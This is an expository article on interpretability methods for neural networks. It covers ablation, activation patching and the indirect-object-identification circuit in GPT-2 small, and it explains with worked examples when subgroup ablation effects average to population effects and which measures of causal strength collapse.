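# From subgroup effects to overall causal influence in neural networks when effects interact

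## What are subgroup effects and overall influence in a neural network?

A neural network turns an input into an output through many small calculations. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside these networks and try to find out which parts produce which behaviour. They mostly do this by disabling or replacing one part, running the network again and recording how much the result changes. The average change on one kind of input is the part's subgroup effect. Overall influence is a looser notion, roughly how much the part matters across all the inputs in question. Inferring overall influence from subgroup effects takes some care, because a part may matter a great deal on some inputs and hardly at all on others, and because other parts sometimes take over when one is disabled.

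### Components and the residual stream

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on separately. In an image classifier, a component may be a single unit. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the usual components are attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another, and MLP layers, which rework the information at each position. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP, for 144 heads in all. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

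Every layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, from which later layers read. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, use notation close to that of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In a simplified form, the attention step of one layer is

x → x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x),

where x is the stream as it enters the layer and each h is the output of one head. Suppose the stream arrives with a value of 1.0 in the direction that favours "Mary" over "John" as the next word. One head adds 0.8, another takes away 0.3, the other ten add nothing, and the stream goes on with 1.5. Because the sum also carries everything that earlier layers wrote, information can always travel around a component. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call this route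 the component's bypass. When a researcher replaces the output of one head, later layers therefore receive a mixture, one altered contribution on top of an otherwise unaltered stream.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than other measures, partly because it changes roughly in proportion to what is added to the stream. In their example, a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name, the wrong answer, by 1 raises the logit difference by 1 whatever the starting point. Adding 2 to a logit may raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

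### Ablation, patching and attribution

Ablating a component means replacing its output, and the three usual methods differ in the replacement they use. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary" on one prompt, 1.5 on average over a set of reference prompts, and −0.4 on some other prompt. Zero ablation replaces the 2.0 with 0, mean ablation with 1.5, and resample ablation with −0.4. If the outputs of later components stayed the same, the logit difference would fall by 2.0, 0.5 or 2.4, respectively. A head's ablation effect is therefore defined only relative to a replacement.

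Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation. They argue that zero is an arbitrary value and that later layers may rely on a component's average output as a kind of constant. Zero ablation also gave them noisy results. Mean ablation keeps what is the same across the reference prompts, such as the fact that a head outputs a name, and removes what varies, such as which name it outputs.

Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on a second input that the researcher chooses. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its components' outputs. She then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's output with the saved value, and looks at the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". A shift towards "Paris" suggests that the component deals with the landmark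 or with recalling its city. If the second input were an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure would find components that track the language of the prompt.

Patching a component's value from a contrasting prompt into the run on the original prompt is the same as resample ablation, and Heimersheim and Nanda call it noising. In denoising, the researcher puts the value from the original prompt into the run on the contrasting prompt and checks whether the right answer comes back. Noising tests whether the model needs the component's original value, while denoising tests whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour. The two can give very different results for the same component.

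Ablation and activation patching both need a separate run for every component. Attribution avoids these runs by using gradients, the slopes of the score with respect to each component's output, which one backward pass computes for all components together. If the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of a component's output, and ablation would lower that output by 4 units, the attribution is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The actual drop in the score might be only 1.2 if the slope flattens as the output falls, because a gradient gives the slope only near the current value. Attribution patching, which estimates the results of activation patching in this way, is mainly a way to search large models quickly.

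### Populations and subgroups

Inputs to a neural network correspond to patients in a drug trial. The population is the distribution of inputs that a claim is about, and a subgroup is any part of that distribution a researcher can pick out. For an image classifier, a subgroup can be one class of images, and for a language model it can be one sentence template, one task, or the tokens in some frequency range.

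Write s(x) for the intact model's score on input x, and s(x; c) for its score on the same input with component c ablated. The effect of c on that single input is

e(c, x) = s(x) − s(x; c).

For a population P and a subgroup g within it,

subgroup effect: E(c | g) = mean of e(c, x) over inputs x from P that belong to g

population effect: E(c) = mean of e(c, x) over all inputs x from P.

A positive E(c) means that the component helps. With resample ablation, the mean is also taken over the inputs that supply the replacements. *AtP* (2024), a paper on fast attribution methods, similarly defines a component's contribution as the absolute expected impact of replacing it, over a distribution of prompt pairs. Unlike E(c), this measure drops the sign, so it gives the same score to a head that adds one logit and a head that subtracts one.

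The researcher chooses P, often by writing a prompt generator, since these formulas do not specify it. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching results do not extend to behaviour outside the prompt distributions in the experiment.

### Two things called interaction

Statisticians speak of an interaction when the effect of one cause depends on the state of something else. In a network the something else may be the input or it may be another component, and researchers use the one word for both. Heterogeneity is the variation of a component's effect from one subgroup of inputs to another. Component interaction is the amount by which the effect of ablating components together differs from the sum of their single effects. For two components,

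I(c, d) = E(c, d) − E(c) − E(d),

where E(c, d) is the effect of ablating both.

Either can occur without the other. The two invented networks below each have two heads and two equally common templates, A and B. The entries are losses in logit difference.

| Ablation | Network 1, A | Network 1, B | Network 2, A | Network 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| head c | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| head d | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
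| both heads | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In network 1, ablating head c has an effect of 2 on template A and 0 on template B, and the effect of ablating both heads always equals the sum of their separate effects. In network 2, the effects are the same on both templates. Ablating one head has an effect of only 0.5 because the other compensates for most of what the ablated head did. Ablating both has an effect of 3, so I(c, d) = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.

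When a component's effect varies across inputs (heterogeneity), its population effect is the average of its effects on each template, weighted by how common the template is. For head c in network 1, this is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. The average is correct by construction as long as the weights match the population. Interaction between components matters for a different sum, which adds the components' effects without weights and keeps the inputs fixed. This sum equals the joint effect only if the interactions vanish or happen to cancel. In network 2, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 but the joint effect is 3, and further averaging over inputs won't close the gap.

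In a real network, dependence on the input and dependence on other components are often linked. A prompt changes what head c contributes partly by changing what the other heads do, so an effect may vary with the input because it varies with other components.

### The IOI task in GPT-2 small

Much of the evidence on subgroup effects and overall influence comes from a small grammatical task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects, with the two names in either order. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

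*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a much lower accuracy for the same model, 79.7%, presumably because it uses a stricter test than comparing two names. This leaves many failures to study. The same population can be divided into subgroups by template, name order or success on the task, and a head whose effect is steady across one grouping may vary across another.

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with path patching, a form of activation patching in which the altered value reaches only selected later components. They took the replacement values from prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. They proposed that a circuit, a subset of the model's components with 26 attention heads, does the task.

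| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | at the second "John", attend back to the first |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | pass information about a name to the word after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | detect the repetition by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
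| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | write against the name to which they attend |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | affect the output more when the name movers are gone |

The first three classes detect the repeated "John". The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject of the sentence) bring that information to the end of the prompt and lower the name movers' attention to "John", so they copy "Mary" instead. It is unclear why the model has heads that push against the right answer, but Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model avoid a large loss when it is wrong. The team discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

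The model kept 87% of its logit difference when the heads outside the circuit were mean-ablated. This measures faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. The experiments did not intervene on the MLP layers, so the 26 heads account only for the attention side of the task.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues later measured each head on 1,000 pairs of prompts, each pairing an IOI prompt with a three-name prompt. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean. Resample ablation of name mover 9.9 lowered the logit difference by 0.294 on average, but the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.60, so the mean describes few individual prompts well. Some of this spread may come from the replacement names, which also changed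 from pair to pair, and the spread alone does not show which templates or names produce it.

### What "overall influence" can mean

Calling head 9.9 important overall can mean several things. The weakest claim is that ablating the head, with replacements from three-name prompts, causes an average loss of 0.294 logits over IOI prompts. A stronger claim is that the head has a uniform role, meaning that it does the same job with much the same effect on every kind of prompt. The average is not enough to show this, since a head whose ablation caused a loss of 2.94 logits on a tenth of the prompts and no loss on the rest would have the same mean.

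Rank compares components, and it can change even when the model and the task stay the same. In the measurements of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, head 9.9 ranks twelfth of 144 by noising and first by denoising. Giving a component a share of the total requires more than ranking it. Ablating all 144 heads caused a drop of 3.68 logits, and an effect of 0.294 is 8% of that, but this is a share in the ordinary sense only if the percentages for all the heads add up to 100, which depends on how the components interact.

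Finally, people often want predictions for new inputs, which is where the choice of population matters most. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into their prompts, so that both names occurred twice. The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, and GPT-2 small scored the wrong name higher on 23% of the prompts. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". This could not happen in the original prompts, so no average over those prompts included it.

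## When do subgroup effects average to the population effect?

Subgroup effects average exactly to the population effect when both are mean differences in score and the average weights each subgroup by its share of the inputs. This holds no matter how much the effect varies between subgroups. Other effect measures, including odds ratios and the percentages researchers often quote for circuits, follow different rules, and some have no averaging rule.

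### The averaging rule

The rule is a case of the law of total expectation: the mean over a whole equals the sum of the means over its parts, each multiplied by the part's share. Divide the population into subgroups 1 to k, and let p(g) be the share of inputs that fall in subgroup g. The quantity to average is e(c, x), the effect of ablating component c on input x. Then

E(c) = p(1) × E(c | 1) + p(2) × E(c | 2) + … + p(k) × E(c | k).

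With a finite set of inputs, we can calculate the population effect by adding up the individual effects one subgroup at a time and dividing by the number of inputs. This requires no assumptions about the network. It works even if effects have opposite signs in different subgroups or other components compensate for the ablation on only some inputs, because each e(c, x) already includes the rest of the network's response.

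Suppose that ablating a certain head lowers the logit difference by 2.0 on 20% of prompts, makes no difference on 50%, and raises it by 1.0 on the remaining 30%. The subgroup effects are +2.0, 0 and −1.0, and the population effect is

0.2 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1.0) = 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

No subgroup has an effect of exactly 0.1, but 0.1 is still the correct mean.

Medical statisticians use the same rule for drug trials. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, work through data on a blood pressure treatment. Over five years it lowered the probability of a stroke by 0.080 among patients at moderate risk and by 0.006 among patients at mild risk. With 53% of the patients in the first group and 47% in the second, the average is 0.53 × 0.080 + 0.47 × 0.006 = 0.045, which matches the effect in the whole trial. (Their formula has the two shares the other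 way round, but only this assignment gives their total.)

Researchers can measure individual effects directly in networks, but not in patients. A patient either takes the drug or does not, so nobody can observe its effect on an individual, as Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999) point out in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*. Trials instead compare the averages of two groups and rely on randomisation to make the groups alike. With a network, a researcher can run the same input through both the intact and the ablated versions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the activations and the output as fully determined once the input and the intervention are fixed, so the two runs give e(c, x) exactly. In resample ablation the replacement comes from a randomly drawn input, but the result is fixed once that input has been drawn.

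Interpretability researchers can also detect effects that cancel out, because they can look at the effect on each prompt. Greenland and colleagues describe a population in which a treatment causes the outcome in half the members and prevents it in the other half. The average effect is zero although the treatment affects everyone, and researchers could not discover this from a trial that compares only group averages. The same might be true of the 50% of prompts with a mean effect of 0 in the example above, where the effect could be +3 on some prompts and −3 on others.

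### Conditions on the subgroups, weights and outcome

The subgroups must not overlap, and together they must cover the population. If the researcher in the example never tests the 30% of prompts on which the head does harm, the other two subgroups average to 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57, almost six times the true population effect. Prompts that mention a store and prompts that name Mary first are both reasonable subgroups, but an average over the two would double-count the prompts that belong to both.

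The weights must be the subgroups' shares of the population that the claim is about, which often differ from their shares of the test set. A researcher who tests 100 prompts from each of the three subgroups and takes the plain mean gets (2.0 + 0 − 1.0) / 3 = 0.33 instead of 0.1. Equal samples are still sensible if she then weights the subgroup means by the population shares. Suppose every prompt in a subgroup has the same effect. The standard deviation across the population is then about 1.04, ten times the mean, and a simple random sample would need about 440 prompts to bring the standard error down to 0.05. Sampling each subgroup separately removes this error in the invented case, but in real data it removes only the part that comes from differences between subgroups.

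All the subgroup effects must also be measured for the same outcome and on the same scale. Averaging a drop of 0.4 in accuracy on one template with a drop of 2 logits on another is clearly a mistake, but the same mistake is easier to miss when all the effects are percentages. Dividing each subgroup's drop by the intact model's score on that subgroup puts the subgroups on different scales.

Finally, the ablation must be the same in every subgroup and in the whole population. This condition is easy to violate without noticing, particularly with mean ablation (see the end of this section).

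### Collapsible measures

Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its population value is always a weighted average of its subgroup values, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. A measure is directly collapsible if those weights are the subgroups' shares of the population. Mean differences are directly collapsible. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2017) prove this in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* by splitting each difference into its two terms and averaging them separately.

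Odds ratios are not collapsible at all. The odds of a right answer are the accuracy divided by the error rate. Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy from 0.9 to 0.5 on one half of the inputs and from 0.5 to 0.1 on the other half. The odds fall from 9 to 1 in the first half and from 1 to 1/9 in the second, so the odds ratio (intact over ablated) is 9 in both. Over all inputs, accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.3, so the odds fall from 7/3 to 3/7 and the odds ratio is 49/9, or about 5.4.

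| Measure | First half | Second half | All inputs | Weights that give the value for all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | share of inputs |
| Accuracy kept (ablated ÷ intact) | 56% | 20% | 43% | share of the intact model's right answers |
| Growth in errors (ablated ÷ intact) | 5.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | share of the intact model's errors |
| Odds ratio (intact ÷ ablated) | 9 | 9 | 5.4 | none |

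Any weighted average of 9 and 9 is 9, so no weights can produce 5.4. Huitfeldt and colleagues make the same argument with an invented drug that raises the risk of an outcome from 0.5 to 0.75 in men and from 0.25 to 0.5 in women. The odds ratio is 3 for each sex, but only about 2.8 for a population that is a quarter men. This happens because odds grow faster and faster as accuracy approaches 1. Accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 average to 0.7, which has odds of 2.3, while the average of their odds is 5.

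Greenland and colleagues argue that a gap like the one between 9 and 5.4 can arise without bias, so better data would not remove it. In their example, a treatment raises the probability of response from 0.6 to 0.8 in one half of a population and from 0.2 to 0.4 in the other. The odds ratio is 2.67 in each half and 2.25 overall. There is no confounding, because they specify the true response with and without treatment. All three odds ratios are correct, but it would be a mistake to take 2.25 as an estimate of the effect within the halves. Similarly, running every input through both the intact and the ablated network avoids comparing unlike groups, but it doesn't make the subgroup odds ratios average to the overall one.

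A factor that changes only how hard the inputs are can therefore change the pooled odds ratio. *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (Remiro-Azócar, 2022) derives this for a covariate that affects the outcome but not the treatment's effect. In a linear model, the population effect on the difference scale does not depend on such a covariate, but on the odds scale it generally does. If the easy inputs in the table made up 90% of the population instead of half, the pooled odds ratio would rise from 5.4 to 7.2, while both subgroup odds ratios stayed at 9 and the drop in accuracy stayed at 0.4.

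### The weights for a ratio

A ratio sits between these two cases. It has weights that work, but they are not the subgroup shares. Write s(g) for the intact model's accuracy in subgroup g, a(g) for its accuracy after the ablation, and S for the intact accuracy over all inputs. The share of accuracy that survives in the population is then

Σ p(g) × a(g) / S = Σ [p(g) × s(g) / S] × [a(g) / s(g)].

The first bracket is the subgroup's weight and the second is its ratio. Huitfeldt and colleagues give the weight a simple interpretation, which in networks becomes the subgroup's share of all the inputs that the intact model gets right. In the example, the first half supplies 9 of every 14 right answers and the second half 5. The weighted average is 9/14 × 56% + 5/14 × 20% = 43%, which matches the population ratio. Weighting by each half's share of all inputs gives 38%. Dividing intact accuracy by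 ablated accuracy instead would require weights based on the ablated model's right answers.

Ratios also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. The ablation lowers accuracy by the same amount in both halves, but its relative effect on accuracy is larger in the second half, where only 20% of the original accuracy remains, and its relative effect on errors is larger in the first, where they multiply by five. Whether the effect is heterogeneous therefore depends on the measure. In Colnet and colleagues' stroke trial, for example, treated patients had 0.6 times the stroke risk of untreated patients in both risk groups, but the absolute reductions differed by a factor of 13. This doesn't settle which measure better expresses a component's strength.

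Subgroup values can also fail to average to the population value when the measure is the reciprocal of an effect. Doctors often report the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must take a drug to prevent one bad outcome, or 1 divided by the risk difference. In the stroke trial it is 13 for moderate-risk patients, 167 for mild-risk patients and 22 for everyone, but the average weighted by subgroup shares is 85. The equivalent for a network is the number of prompts on which a researcher has to ablate a component to cause one extra error. Colnet and colleagues prove that this kind of measure isn't collapsible. They also find that its population value always lies between the subgroup values, but this holds only if the effect has the same sign in every subgroup. If an ablation lowers accuracy by 0.2 in one half of the inputs and raises it by 0.1 in the other, the subgroup numbers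 are 5 and −10, and the population's number is 20.

We can avoid all of these difficulties by averaging the intact model's outcomes over the subgroups, averaging the ablated model's outcomes in the same way, and then computing the measure from the two averages. Huitfeldt and colleagues recommend this for any measure, including odds ratios. It requires the raw scores for each subgroup, so readers can't do it when a paper reports only ratios.

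### Averaged logit differences

On a single prompt, the logit difference is the model's log odds of "Mary" over "John", so the effect of an ablation on that prompt is a log odds ratio. Log odds ratios, like odds ratios, are not collapsible, so the logit difference appears to have the same problem.

Wang and colleagues compute a logit difference for each prompt and then take the mean over prompts, both for the full model and for their circuit. Because they average last, each prompt contributes one number to each mean. The averaging rule therefore applies in full to the difference between the two means, which is an ordinary mean difference.

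The figures from the table illustrate the contrast if we read them as probabilities on individual prompts. Suppose that, counting only the two names, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the rest, and that ablating a head lowers these to 0.5 and 0.1. The logit difference falls from 2.2 to 0 on the first half and from 0 to −2.2 on the second, so the mean effect is 2.2 both in each subgroup and overall. A researcher who first averaged the probabilities, to 0.7 before ablation and 0.3 after, and then took the log odds ratio would get 1.7.

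Wang and colleagues also report the mean probability of the right name, which is 49% for the intact model. A drop in this mean also follows the averaging rule. But the two measures can rank the subgroups differently, because a given change in logits changes the probability most when the probability starts near one half.

### Normalised scores

Circuit researchers usually express a result as a percentage of the intact model's performance. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit has a logit difference of 2 on the first and 1 on the second. The circuit recovers 50% and 100%, which average to 75%. But its mean logit difference is 1.5 and the intact model's is 2.5, which gives a recovery of 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%. This second calculation weights each prompt by the intact model's logit difference, so the first prompt counts four times as much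 as the second: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%.

The figure of 87% for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is a ratio of means. Wang and colleagues found that the full model's mean logit difference was 3.56 and that the circuit's was 0.46 lower, a shortfall of 13%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the evaluation and also calculated the percentage for each prompt. The mean of these percentages was substantially higher.

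A few prompts can dominate that second calculation. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with recoveries of tens of thousands of percent. Such values arise easily when the intact model's logits for the two names are nearly equal. If the intact model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the recovery is 20,000%, and one such prompt among 99 others at 87% raises the mean to 286%. In a ratio of means, the same prompt would barely change the result. Even apart from the outliers, the scores varied widely, with an interquartile range of up to 50%, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but unfaithful on many single prompts. The ratio of means is the more stable summary of the whole distribution, but it does not show this spread.

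Negative scores are worse, because they produce negative weights. Suppose the intact model has a mean logit difference of 4 on one half of the prompts and −1 on the other, where it tends to pick the wrong name. A circuit scores 3 and −1 on the same halves. It recovers 75% in the first half and 100% in the second, yet the ratio of means is (3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 67%, lower than either. Colnet and colleagues avoid this by allowing ratios only for outcomes that keep one sign and never reach zero. Mean logit differences on the ordinary IOI prompts are well above zero, so the problem there arises mostly for single prompts. On a task that the model often fails, whole subgroups may have means near or below zero.

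Combining percentages from different subgroups therefore requires the intact model's score for each subgroup. Miller and colleagues report higher recovery when the repeated name comes first in the sentence than when it comes second. To find the recovery over both name orders, a reader would need the intact model's mean logit difference for each order and the share of prompts with that order.

### Absolute values and ranks

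Many researchers care more about how strongly a component acts than about the direction, so they take absolute values. The result depends on whether they do this before or after averaging. In the running example, the absolute value of the population effect is 0.1. Taking the absolute value of each subgroup effect before averaging gives 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.7. If the middle subgroup consists of prompts with effects of +3 and −3 in equal numbers, and the effect is the same for every prompt within each of the other two subgroups, taking the absolute value for each prompt before averaging gives 0.4 + 1.5 + 0.3 = 2.2.

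The figures always come out in this order, or equal, because opposite effects can cancel only if they are averaged before taking absolute values. The per-prompt version follows the averaging rule because each prompt has its own absolute effect, which can be averaged like any other number. However, it measures how much the ablation changes the score, not whether the component helps. The middle version has the drawback that its value depends on how the researcher chose the subgroups. Splitting the subgroups further can only raise that value or leave it unchanged.

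Some scores discard the sign of an effect even though their formulas contain no explicit absolute value. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) measure how far the ablated model's predictions depart from the intact model's. Their score averages correctly over subgroups but, like the absolute contributions in *AtP*, does not distinguish heads that help from heads that harm. Li and Janson also mention comparing predictions with the correct labels, which does distinguish them.

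Ranks omit the sizes of the effects. For example, head c might have effects of 5, 0.5 and 0.5 on three equally common templates, while head d has an effect of 1 on each. Head d ranks first on two of the three templates and has the better average rank, but head c has the larger population effect, 2 against 1. To rank heads for the population, one should average their effects first. Medians have a similar defect, because one cannot in general recover a population's median from the medians of its subgroups. In the running example, the median effect is 0 if each subgroup is uniform.

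### When the ablation differs between subgroups

Suppose a component has activations of 3 and 5 on the two inputs in subgroup A, and −3 and −5 on the two in subgroup B. The model's score equals the activation in A and minus the activation in B, so the intact scores are 3 and 5 in each subgroup, with a mean of 4.

A researcher who studies the subgroups separately might mean-ablate the component with each subgroup's own mean. In A, she replaces both activations with 4, and both scores become 4. In B, she replaces both activations with −4, and both scores again become 4 because the score there is the negative of the activation. The mean score doesn't change in either subgroup, so both effects are 0. Another researcher studies all four inputs together and uses the global mean, which is 0. Every score becomes 0, so the effect is 4 in A, in B and overall.

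| Replacement value | Effect in A | Effect in B | Population effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| the subgroup's own mean (4 in A, −4 in B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the global mean (0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The averaging rule holds within each row. It fails only when the subgroup effects come from the first row and the population effect from the second. In this example, the component affects the rest of the model only through its sign, which identifies the subgroup an input belongs to. Subgroup means preserve this information, but the global mean removes it.

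*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its mean over a reference set and the deviation from that mean. Mean ablation keeps the mean and removes the deviation. Using subgroup means instead of a global mean moves the differences between subgroups from the deviation into the mean. Li and Janson distinguish total ablation, where the replacement value is independent of the input, from partial ablation, where it may depend on the input. By their definitions, ablating with a subgroup's own mean is total within the subgroup but partial over the population, because the replacement value depends on which subgroup the input belongs to.

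This issue arises in the IOI experiments. Wang and colleagues computed their means separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammar, since the same token position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. Their averages over the 15 templates are population effects of an ablation that preserves information about the template, so they don't measure what a head contributes by carrying that information. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) also uses replacements that depend on the input's class. It replaces a head's output with the head's mean output over inputs from the opposite class.

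Under mean ablation, the subgroup effects can also change with the mix of inputs, because the global mean depends on that mix. If A made up three quarters of the inputs in the toy example, the global mean would be 2, and the effects would be 2 in A and 6 in B instead of 4 in each. Reweighting the old subgroup effects would still give 4, but the correct population effect would be 3.

Optimal ablation, Li and Janson's own method, has the same dependence. It replaces the component's output with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss on the chosen inputs. A constant chosen for one subgroup does at least as well on that subgroup as a constant chosen for the whole population, so the subgroup effects average to at most the population effect. In the toy network, with squared error against the intact scores as the loss, the best constants for the subgroups are 4 and −4, each with a loss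 of 1, while the best single constant is 0, with a loss of 17.

Ablation methods can also give very different results in real models. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson found that for the median component, optimal ablation produced 33% of the loss from mean ablation, 18% of the loss from resample ablation and 11% of the loss from zero ablation. They attribute the extra loss from the other methods to "spoofing", in which a replacement value passes misleading information to later layers as well as removing information. Combining a zero-ablation result from one template with a mean-ablation result from another could therefore distort an average severalfold.

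Two experiments that both claim to zero a head may zero different things. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing a head's output before the layer mixes its heads together with zeroing some channels after the mixing, which is an easy mistake to make in code. On a copying task, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. The correct method, zeroing before the mixing, ranked the 144 heads very similarly on two separate sets of inputs (rank correlation 0.974), so the choice of inputs mattered far less here than how the intervention was coded.

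Other results are less sensitive to the choice of replacement. In an experiment on how GPT-2 small recalls facts, *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranks 24 groups of components, and the first MLP layer comes first whether the replacement is zero, a mean or the value from another input. This agreement supports a claim about which group matters most, but it doesn't justify averaging the three kinds of measurement together, because their sizes can differ even when the order is the same.

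## Which measure of causal strength should be used?

The difference in score is the best default for measuring how much an ablation changes a model's behaviour on a given population. Causal power, a measure from psychology, is more useful for applying a strength estimated in one context to another, but it relies on an independence assumption that neural networks often violate. Both measures have valid weights, so averaging rules alone are not enough to choose between them.

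### The main measures

*Probabilistic Measures of Causal Strength* (Fitelson and Hitchcock, 2011) surveys proposals for measuring how strongly one yes-or-no variable causes another. In a network, the cause can be a component being intact, and the effect can be the model answering correctly. Let s be the model's accuracy with the component intact and a its accuracy with the component ablated. The table shows four of the measures, with values for an invented component in two contexts. Ablating it lowers accuracy from 0.6 to 0.2 in context 1 and from 0.9 to 0.8 in context 2.

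| Measure | Formula | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference (Eells) | s − a | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ratio (Lewis) | s ÷ a | 3 | 1.1 |
| Causal power (Cheng) | (s − a) ÷ (1 − a) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the effect given the cause (Pearl and Halpern) | s | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Some other proposals are closely related to these. The statistician I. J. Good used the logarithm of (1 − a) ÷ (1 − s), which is ordinally equivalent to causal power, meaning that it always ranks causes in the same order. The philosopher Patrick Suppes compared the probability of the effect given the cause with its overall probability. Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, objects that this makes strength depend on the design of the experiment. In a trial with 100 treated and 50 untreated patients, Suppes's measure cannot exceed 1/3, but with the group sizes swapped it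 can reach 2/3. Similarly, a network component's strength would depend on the proportion of ablated runs the researcher included.

Most of the measures also require a choice of contrast, which for a component is the replacement value. Borner (2023), in *Causal Explanations*, imagines a drug trial in which 5% of people get a headache at a dose of 0 mg, 20% at 100 mg, and 40% at both 199 mg and 200 mg. The causal power of the 200 mg dose is therefore 0.37 compared with 0 mg, 0.25 compared with 100 mg, and 0 compared with 199 mg. Borner recommends a contrast that does not itself influence the effect. This is hard to guarantee in a network because replacement values can cause spoofing, but a difference is still informative if the researcher states which replacement was used.

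### Adding over exclusive outcomes

Sprenger argues for the difference measure from a few general principles. He assumes throughout that causal strength depends only on the probability of the effect with the cause and its probability with the cause's contrast. Strength must never fall when the first probability rises, or rise when the second does. He calls this assumption Generalized Difference-Making.

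He also adds the separability of effects, a condition on outcomes that cannot occur together. Suppose a teacher sets more homework, and students can pass an exam with honours, pass normally or fail. The homework's causal strength for passing either way should be higher than its strength for passing with honours only if the homework also makes a normal pass more likely. It should be lower if the homework makes a normal pass less likely, and the two strengths should be equal if the homework makes no difference to a normal pass.

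The same test applies to a language model's next word. Suppose ablating a head lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.7 to 0.5, leaves "John" at 0.2 and raises the total for all other words from 0.1 to 0.3. Since the head doesn't affect the probability of "John", its strength for "Mary or John" should equal its strength for "Mary". The difference is 0.2 for both, but the ratio falls from 1.4 for "Mary" to 1.3 for "Mary or John", and causal power rises from 0.4 to 0.67.

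Sprenger's proof of the first theorem shows that any measure satisfying both principles is ordinally equivalent to the difference, which is slightly weaker than the theorem's claim that the measure is the difference. For example, the cube of the difference also satisfies both principles, but it does not average in the same way. If a component's effects are 0.4 and 0.1 on two equal halves of the inputs, the population effect is their mean, 0.25. The cubes are 0.064 and 0.001, with a mean of 0.033, while the cube of the population effect is 0.016. Separability therefore supports ranking components by the difference, but preferring the plain difference to its cube requires a further reason, such as the averaging rule.

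With the plain difference, effects on mutually exclusive outcomes can also be added. If a head raises the probability of "Mary" by 0.2 and lowers that of "John" by 0.1, it raises the probability of "Mary or John" by 0.1. This applies to different outcomes of one ablation on one set of inputs, and does not justify adding effects across subgroups or components.

### Multiplying along a path

Sprenger's second argument is about chains of causes. If C affects E only through an intermediate X, he proposes that the strength of C for E should be the strength of C for X multiplied by the strength of X for E. A chain is then never stronger than its weakest link, the order of the links does not matter, and adding a perfect link leaves the chain's strength unchanged. Multiplication is the simplest operation with these properties, and coefficients in linear models already multiply along a chain.

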